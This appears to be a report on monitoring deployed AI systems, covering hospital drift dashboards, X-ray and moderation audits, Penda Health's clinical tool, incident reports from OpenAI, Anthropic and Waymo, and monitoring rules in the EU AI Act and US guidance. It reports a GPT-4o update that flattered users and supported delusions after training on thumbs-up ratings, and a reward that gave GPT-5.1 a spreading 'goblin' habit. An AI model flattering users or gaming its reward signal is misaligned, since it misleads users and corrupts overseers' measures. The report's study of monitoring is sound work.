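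The dashboard compared inputs from the last two weeks with the training data. One page showed an input in red if its distribution had changed significantly at the 5% level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. The dashboard also ranked the inputs by importance to the model, so the team could look first at those most likely to affect its predictions.

The team's most instructive finding was a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, which help to diagnose heart attacks. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model did not recognise. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old variable. Automatic retraining on recent data might have led the model to work around the missing results without correcting the fault.

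Faust also lists 14 errors from August 2019 to May 2023. Most were ordinary computing problems, such as slow databases, an unannounced server restart and changes to the data format. The list comes from old emails, so it doesn't show how common each kind of error was. Still, it suggests that experiments with artificial drift leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Counting daily predictions can reveal some of these failures, because a count of zero usually means something has broken.

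When the team found a problem, it used four colours to tell clinicians what to do. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change to the layout. Yellow meant clinicians should use the tool with caution, for example because scores were a day old, and red meant they should stop using it until it was repaired. The team found it harder to agree on how much drift should count as a problem. One person might ignore a 5% shift that another thought urgent, so the team discussed such cases by email.

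Control Tower's average prediction rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust calls statistically significant but functionally small. If that means percentage points, the rise adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which could matter for a model that gives most patients a risk close to zero. Two weeks of charts would not show such a slow rise.

Above all, the account can't show whether Control Tower stayed accurate. Predictions can stay stable while accuracy falls, just as the council's assistant would have given the same answers before and after the savings limit changed. Reviewing even 50 randomly chosen patients every few months would have given the team some evidence about accuracy, although doctors who act on the model's advice also affect who receives palliative care.

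### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

Radiology departments commonly check their work through discrepancy audits, which look for cases where a second reading disagrees with the first report. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that these audits stop working when an AI system reports an X-ray as normal and no radiologist looks at it, because there is no human report to compare with the AI's.

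UK law currently requires a human to sign off every radiology report, so hospitals there can't let AI report X-rays on its own. There is pressure to change the law, because the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. One product, made by Oxipit, already has European approval to report normal chest X-rays without human review.

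Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal. They don't expect reports of harm to be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices and a missed tumour might take months to be discovered.

To see how much a sample could reveal, suppose a group of hospitals takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 40,000 are abnormal. Their AI has a sensitivity of 99% and correctly clears half of the normal images. This performance is similar to published results, in which systems with sensitivities above 99% cleared 28% to 67% of normal images.

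| | Sensitivity of 99% | Sensitivity of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | 400 | 1,200 |
| Share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Abnormal X-rays expected in a random 300 | 4 | 12 |

If the hospitals investigated whenever radiologists found eight or more abnormal images among 300, they would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity had not changed. They would detect the fall to 97% almost nine times in ten. Reading 300 X-rays takes about 1% of the work that the AI saves.

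The low-prevalence effect could distort the result, since nearly 99% of the cleared X-rays would be normal. If radiologists missed a third of the abnormal ones, they would find fewer than three instead of four, and the AI would look safer than it is. To reduce this effect, the hospitals could mix the sampled X-rays, unmarked, into radiologists' ordinary work. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists some random normal X-rays for a different reason: people who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

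The hospitals would also need to agree on what "normal" means. An old scar on the lung may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease but worth investigating in someone younger. Without a written definition, many of the disagreements in the sample would be about what counts as normal rather than missed disease. The proposal has no results yet, so nobody knows how well it would work in a busy department.

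### What online platforms remove and what they miss

Social media companies use software to find posts that break their rules, and they commonly publish the share of removed posts that the software found before any user reported them. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook put this figure at about 95% for hate speech. The figure covers only posts that Facebook removed, so it does not show that the software catches nearly all hate speech.

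Suppose a platform removes 1,000 hateful posts, of which software found 950 and users reported 50. The automatic share is 95%, however many hateful posts the platform missed. If 100 remain online, it has removed 91% of the total. If 19,000 remain, it has removed 5%. The automatic share can also rise because users stop reporting posts.

Prevalence measures how often people see posts that break the rules. Unlike the automatic share, it covers posts that neither the software nor any user had noticed. To estimate it, the company takes a random sample of views, meaning occasions on which someone saw a post, and human reviewers decide whether each post breaks the rules. In the same quarter of 2020, Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech.

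In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook employees had estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. This estimate is compatible with an automatic share of 95% because the two percentages have different denominators.

Counting views instead of posts makes sense if the aim is to limit how many people see harmful material, since one popular post can do more damage than 1,000 that nobody reads. However, it requires a large sample. If 0.1% of views are of posts that break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about ten of them, and the estimate could easily fall between 0.04% and 0.16%. With 100,000 views, the range would narrow to about 0.08% to 0.12%. Companies can reduce the work with stratified review, as the council did.

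Prevalence can be low on average even when a group of users sees hate speech every day. Reviewers may misunderstand slang or languages they don't know well, and a company that trains its own reviewers in effect decides what counts as a violation. Prevalence is therefore more useful for tracking changes on one platform under the same rules than for judging which of two platforms is safer.

The council could make the same mistake as the platforms by reporting the percentage of known faults that its AI judge found before a tenant complained. The figure might be 95%, but it would omit tenants who never realised their advice was wrong.

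### Unresolved warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who are not physicians, see most patients. It built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician writes it. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow mark means optional advice. A red mark interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but may ignore the advice.

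*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared those to clinicians who had the tool with those to clinicians who did not. Penda had in effect chosen at random which clinicians got it, so the comparison is stronger than an ordinary observational study. OpenAI funded the work, and several of the researchers work there.

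Penda mainly monitored the share of visits "left in red", in which the tool's last check of some part of the record still gave a red warning. If the clinician fixes the problem, the next check will probably be yellow or green. A high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the warnings, didn't read them or disagreed with them, so Penda had to find out which.

The tool also ran in the background for clinicians who couldn't see it, which gave Penda a comparison group. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the warnings were having little effect. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool was responding too slowly, which testing had not revealed. Engineers made the tool faster, colleagues coached each other, and Penda showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians who could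 see the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

Showing people their own scores risks Goodhart's law, since a clinician could reword a note to improve the score without improving the patient's treatment. As a separate check, independent physicians who did not know the tool existed rated a random sample of 5,666 Penda visits. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the main period, after the coaching began, they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors.

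The physicians' ratings also show how good a proxy the colours are. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour the tool gave that part of the visit.

| Last colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

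For history, diagnosis and treatment, worse colours went with more errors. The colour gave no useful information about the choice of tests, so Penda would learn little about wrong tests from red warnings. Even where the colours were informative, many green visits contained errors. Physicians considered a third of green treatments wrong, and a reviewer who read only the red visits would never see them. These results from real patients show the same weakness that the council's review would have if its officers read only flagged conversations.

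Other variables that Penda collected were less informative. Clinicians rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses, and gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of those. Of the patients who had received unsuitable medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only suitable ones. Some patients may have been happy to get the medicine they wanted. A clinic that used returning patients as a proxy for good treatment could therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

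Staff filed only 12 safety reports during the study, although the physicians' ratings imply treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool. Most errors cause no visible harm, so the two figures measure different things, but the reports can't replace a random audit. They were valuable for examining individual cases. One report concerned a baby who died after the tool had given several red warnings. Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because it had not yet started recording acknowledgements.

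The physicians' ratings were noisy. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained an error, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.22 to 0.29, similar to that among the US physicians who compared AI answers in the experiments. Two OpenAI models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. The models' ratings also showed larger benefits from the tool. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings.

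That gap has two plausible explanations. Random labelling mistakes make two groups look more alike, so more consistent judges would find a larger difference. Alternatively, AI judges may prefer notes that clinicians have revised to satisfy another AI, which Korom and colleagues acknowledge as a possible case of Goodhart's law. Data on patients' health might show which explanation is right, but agreement with physicians can't.

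In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients. Experts again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans among clinicians with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore rules out a large increase or a very large reduction in treatment failures, but not a modest reduction.

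The trial shows why patient outcomes are hard to use for monitoring, even when they matter most. Failures were so rare that 9,000 patients were too few to settle the question, and detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. A single clinic would wait years for enough data, so in the meantime it has to rely on expert ratings of treatment, which might improve without patients becoming healthier.

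The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of cases and followed it only partly in another 57%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in 28% of all cases. The advice was usually good, although someone looking only at the high override rate might have concluded that it was bad. Penda could discover this only by having people judge both the warnings and the clinicians' responses.

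### Finding patterns in private conversations

Reading conversations is the best way to find unexpected faults, but a company with millions of users can't read them all, and many users would object if it tried. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, is meant to find patterns without showing staff individual conversations. A language model writes a short description of each conversation without personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model names the groups and arranges them by subject. Clio removes groups that come from too few users and checks the remaining summaries for private information.

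Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known subjects, and Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. In real use, it revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless by itself, so a check that scored them one at a time could have passed them all. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with its existing safety checks and found that the checks had missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs.

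Clio's privacy protections rely partly on a language model following instructions to leave out private details. Google researchers responded with *Urania* (2025), a similar system that adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. It adds random noise and describes groups of conversations with keywords that many conversations share. This makes the privacy guarantee stronger but loses some detail.

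Both systems can miss a rare fault, because it may affect too few people for its group to appear. Clio also sorts conversations mainly by subject, so it may put right and wrong answers in the same group. After the savings limit changed on 1 April, Clio could have shown the council that many tenants were asking about savings, but an officer would still have had to read some of the answers to discover that they were wrong.

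## Incident reports in which the chosen metrics missed the fault

When an AI product goes wrong in public, the company sometimes publishes an explanation. These explanations often include what the company was measuring at the time, which outsiders rarely learn otherwise. The companies below were already tracking many variables, but in most cases users noticed the fault first.

### An update that flattered its users

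On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic; it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

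OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results were generally good on offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions to cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of people and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. These people seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for.

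OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague objection. It went ahead because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment, and people often like flattery. The update had also added these ratings to the training rewards, so OpenAI was training the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then using them to judge the result, which risks making them a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

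No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A simple test is to ask the model the same question twice, with the user favouring opposite answers, and count how often it agrees with the user both times. If the old version did this in 10 of 200 pairs and the new one in 40, the problem would be obvious however much users liked the new version. OpenAI could also have asked the testers who were uneasy about the new version to read a batch of its answers and note exactly what bothered them.

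After the release, OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Engineers changed its instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial with volunteers and clearer announcements of small updates. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, but some may enjoy it for months, so measuring satisfaction can't replace testing for sycophancy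 directly.

The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so the incident doesn't settle how much weight their hunches deserve. If they doubted half of all updates, acting on every doubt would block half of all releases. An organisation can measure how reliable its testers' doubts are by recording each tester's verdict before a release and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

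### Three server faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first the company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

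| Fault | How it arose | What users could see | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, often several in a row | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should be rare | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
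| Missing tokens | New code exposed a bug that could discard the most probable token | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time | Late August to 12 September |

The third fault was the hardest to find. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens for Claude to choose from, but under certain conditions it left out the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

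Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, engineers' spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations did not show the decline because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right, and because the scores varied too much by chance.

Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a fault that affects few requests. The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 40% of those sent to the wrong server. At 0.8%, its score falls by 0.3 percentage points, and Anthropic would need about 97,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 16%, the score falls by 6.4 points and about 260 questions would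 be enough, but only if the test ran on the affected servers during that hour. A test on Google's cloud platform would not have detected the fault, which affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests there.

The share of requests affected also understates how many people the fault reached. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

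For each fault, a specific measurement was more sensitive than overall answer quality. For misrouting, that measurement is the share of ordinary requests that reach the long-input servers. For corrupted output, a program can count unexpected characters, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process. For the missing tokens, engineers can run the same calculation on different hardware and compare the results. Anthropic's engineers eventually isolated this bug with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors.

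None of these checks requires anyone to read a private conversation, which is an advantage because Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. The limits protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Users who reported a problem therefore both warned the company and supplied an example.

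The reports were still confusing because three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much worse. Staff did not immediately connect the jump to the change. A chart of daily complaints with every system change marked on it might have helped, although if a company changes something every day, any jump will coincide with a change, whether or not the change caused it.

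Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. It also planned tools for investigating feedback without weakening users' privacy.

### Complaints without one large fault

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025, with less clear-cut results. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. The team moved all employees to the same setup as customers and began linking each complaint to the hardware that handled the request. It was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day.

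The team found several small faults rather than one large one. Codex did slightly worse on some older hardware. It also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which happened in a growing share of sessions. Another bug made it switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Claude users had seen a similar symptom that summer, so a count of unexpected characters could have revealed both faults.

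Codex users also complained that tasks were taking longer, although latency had improved. In a few of the sessions they reported, the model was retrying tasks with increasingly long time limits. A task could take a long time even if each request was fast, so the useful metric was the time from a user's instruction to the finished work.

Some of the complaints may have come from changes in how people used Codex. Tibo notes that users were connecting Codex to more external tools and that it works best with simple setups. A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

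### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic received another run of complaints in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, its coding agent. By mid-April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had reported them. Nine days after that article, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

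On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and Anthropic misjudged which its users would prefer. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but the share of people who keep a default is a poor proxy for what they want. Users said they would rather have the higher setting, and Anthropic restored it on 7 April.

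The second change, which Anthropic released on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can later see why it made an edit. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Few tests include an hour's break, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

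Monitoring resource use might have revealed this bug sooner. Clearing the reasoning stopped the software from reusing stored parts of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. If the company had compared this reuse before and after long breaks, it would probably have seen a sharp drop without having to judge any answers.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction for Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. If that was a fall from 80% to 77%, a test would need about 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it,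 so a small evaluation could easily have missed it. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. An evaluation that called the models directly would have shown nothing wrong, even if it ran all day on the live servers. Finding the reasoning bug would have required using the public version of Claude Code and pausing for an hour in the middle of a task.

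Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. For changes that could make the model less capable, it will also add a waiting period and release them gradually.

### A habit that lowered no score

Some faults don't make any test score worse. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the chatbot's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

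OpenAI found the source by breaking the count down by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The training reward for this personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers that didn't use the personality.

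OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in Codex.

Ordinary metrics did not reveal the problem because an answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct, safe and popular with users. Whether the mention is appropriate depends on the context: it may be charming in a chat about films but is out of place in a council's letter about rent arrears.

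Counting the right word is easy once someone has thought of it. A company could avoid guessing which word to count by comparing the frequency of every word between versions, but testing so many words would create a lot of false alarms. It would be more practical to rank the words by how much their frequency had grown and have someone read examples of the top 50. OpenAI says the investigation led to new tools for auditing how its models behave.

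### Limits of incident reports

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose what to include. Outsiders can't check some of the claims, such as Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes the company for taking seven weeks to explain the 2026 problems, while users assumed they were doing something wrong. Anthropic says it announced the first change inside the product, but that notice could not have covered a bug nobody had found yet.

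In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes this to new software that made the cars move on as if they were in the way of the bus. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, but engineers didn't identify the pattern until October.

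Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, but no collisions occurred, so crash statistics could not reveal the fault. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A better metric for this fault is the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. Waymo updated its software in November and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), believed the cars were now better than human drivers in this situation. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the update.

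NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a later case with a different cause. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Anyone who monitored only the software would have missed the human error. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so performing better than human drivers would be a rather low standard here.

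Hindsight is a problem even when an account is complete and honest. After its 2026 incident, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the change that contained the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic does not report how many sound changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged. Before adopting a variable because it would have caught the last incident, an organisation should calculate it for several uneventful months and count the false alarms.

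Finally, faults that nobody notices don't lead to incident reports. This makes user complaints look more reliable than they are, because most of these investigations began with complaints. Large companies also have enough users for a rare fault to attract attention. If a fault affected 0.8% of the council's 50,000 monthly conversations, it would reach 400 tenants. If one in 100 of them complained, the council would get four extra complaints. The council normally gets 11 a month, and would get 15 or more by chance in about one month in seven.

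Even that assumes tenants can tell that something is wrong, which is easier with stray Thai characters than with an old savings limit.

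## What regulators require and what published plans contain

Regulators mostly ask for a monitoring plan and leave its contents to the organisation, which involves some guesswork about which variables to track. A few hospitals have published parts of their plans, which show what they chose to include. Laws and plans show what regulators demand and what organisations intend to do, but not whether the monitoring finds faults.

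### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes two ways for a system to qualify. It may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices (Annex I), or have a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency calls by urgency. Regulation depends more on a system's purpose than on its technology, so a language model that does a hospital's paperwork may face only transparency rules, but the same model becomes regulated medical software if it gives advice about a particular patient.

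Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must use it to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance for as long as the AI system is in use. The data can come from deployers or other sources and must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI system interacts with others. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation showing how the AI system complies with the Act.

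A provider that only waits for complaints would therefore break the rule. But Article 72 doesn't specify any metric, threshold or frequency, or require anyone to read outputs. The requirements it refers to include accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight, so a provider needs variables for each. For accuracy, it could choose AUC, sensitivity or the share of flags that are correct. A good AUC doesn't guarantee reliable flags, as the sepsis study at four US health systems showed.

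SpringLex reproduces the original version of the Act, which required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, including a list of elements for every plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, which a law firm's summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls voluntary. Providers still need a plan, but they have more freedom over what goes in it.

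The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. The template might not arrive until three months before the first of these dates, so a sensible provider will draft its plan without waiting for it.

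The start date of Article 72 itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the provider's monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. If that is right, providers of those products must already monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply to them. They would be unwise to assume they can wait until 2028.

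Providers of medical devices and some other products already have monitoring plans under older laws. They may add the AI Act's elements to those plans instead of writing separate ones, as long as this provides an equivalent level of protection.

### What the deployer has to do

Deployers have separate duties that start on the same postponed dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. They must also assign human oversight to people with suitable training and authority. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data suit the system's intended purpose.

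The deployer's monitoring is therefore limited by the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a benefits assistant mention error messages and downtime but not outdated rules, a council could follow them exactly while the assistant tells tenants the wrong savings limit.

Human oversight in Article 26 is closer to approving outputs than to human review, because an overseer watches a system in use and can step in. Like the physicians who edited drafted replies, overseers may miss many faults, and the deployer can't learn from oversight alone how many they missed.

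Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. That is barely long enough for the cancer model at the University of Pennsylvania, which predicts death within 180 days. A bank that predicts default within 12 months would lose its predictions before it could score any of them if it deleted its logs after six months. It makes more sense to keep logs until the outcome is known and has been analysed, if privacy law permits.

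Deployers also depend on suppliers to tell them about changes. Khan and Saeed point out that the company behind a general-purpose model may retrain it, which can change how a medical product behaves even if the hospital changes nothing. The product's developer may be unable to force that company to hand over documents, so Khan and Saeed recommend requiring them in the purchase contract.

### Medical devices in the United States

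The FDA reviews many AI medical devices before they are sold. After that, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can attach monitoring conditions to particular devices. Manufacturers' reports, like Penda Health's 12 safety reports, can't replace a random audit.

The FDA has so far made recommendations and asked questions about routine measurement of accuracy. Its January 2025 draft guidance encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor performance after release. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics to choose and what should trigger a response. It said the request did not propose a policy.

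Few manufacturers seem to volunteer a plan for monitoring after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included one. Some of the other manufacturers may have monitored their products without saying so in their documents, so 9% is not an estimate of how many monitor at all.

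Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that review before sale is not enough, because some devices' outputs become unpredictable only in use, and proposes targeted, low-cost surveillance. Fang and colleagues' policy brief also argues that governance must continue after approval.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, mentions a COVID-19 model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. Unless someone had set a threshold beforehand, staff could keep dismissing scores as low as 0.66 as temporary.

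### Federal agencies, banks and an international standard

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor these systems for poor performance, harmful effects, and changes in the system, its data or its setting. They must also run tests and periodic human reviews where feasible. If an agency can't meet the memorandum's minimum practices, it has to stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

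This requires human review more directly than anything in Article 72 does. But M-25-21 doesn't specify how many outputs people should read or how to choose them. An agency whose staff read only the cases users complained about could argue that it had complied, but it wouldn't know how common the faults were.

US bank regulators connect monitoring more closely to a model's purpose. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance recommends starting with a clear statement of that purpose. The bank then judges how important the model is from its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that depends on it. Important models warrant closer oversight. The bank compares outputs with real outcomes and considers repairing or replacing a model that keeps missing the thresholds the bank has set. It should do this even for vendor models whose code is secret, since comparing outputs with outcomes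 doesn't require the code.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from subject experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get things changed. These experts examine the model and the evidence for it, but the guidance doesn't recommend that they read a sample of outputs.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance is not enforceable and that regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although the Federal Reserve adds that they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A bank's customer-service chatbot falls outside the guidance because it uses generative AI. In April 2026, the regulators said they would ask for information about banks' use of such systems. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described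 the request as planned.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified against it. Clause 9.1 requires an organisation to decide what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. The organisation must also keep records as evidence. The clause applies to the organisation's whole system for managing AI, and the standard has a separate control for monitoring individual AI systems in operation.

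| Document | Who has to follow it | Which variables | Human review of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Enough to check compliance with the Act, with no named metrics | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Those in the provider's instructions | Trained people oversee the system, with no required sample |
| FDA rules and draft guidance | Manufacturers, for serious incidents; wider monitoring is mostly a recommendation | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | No general requirement |
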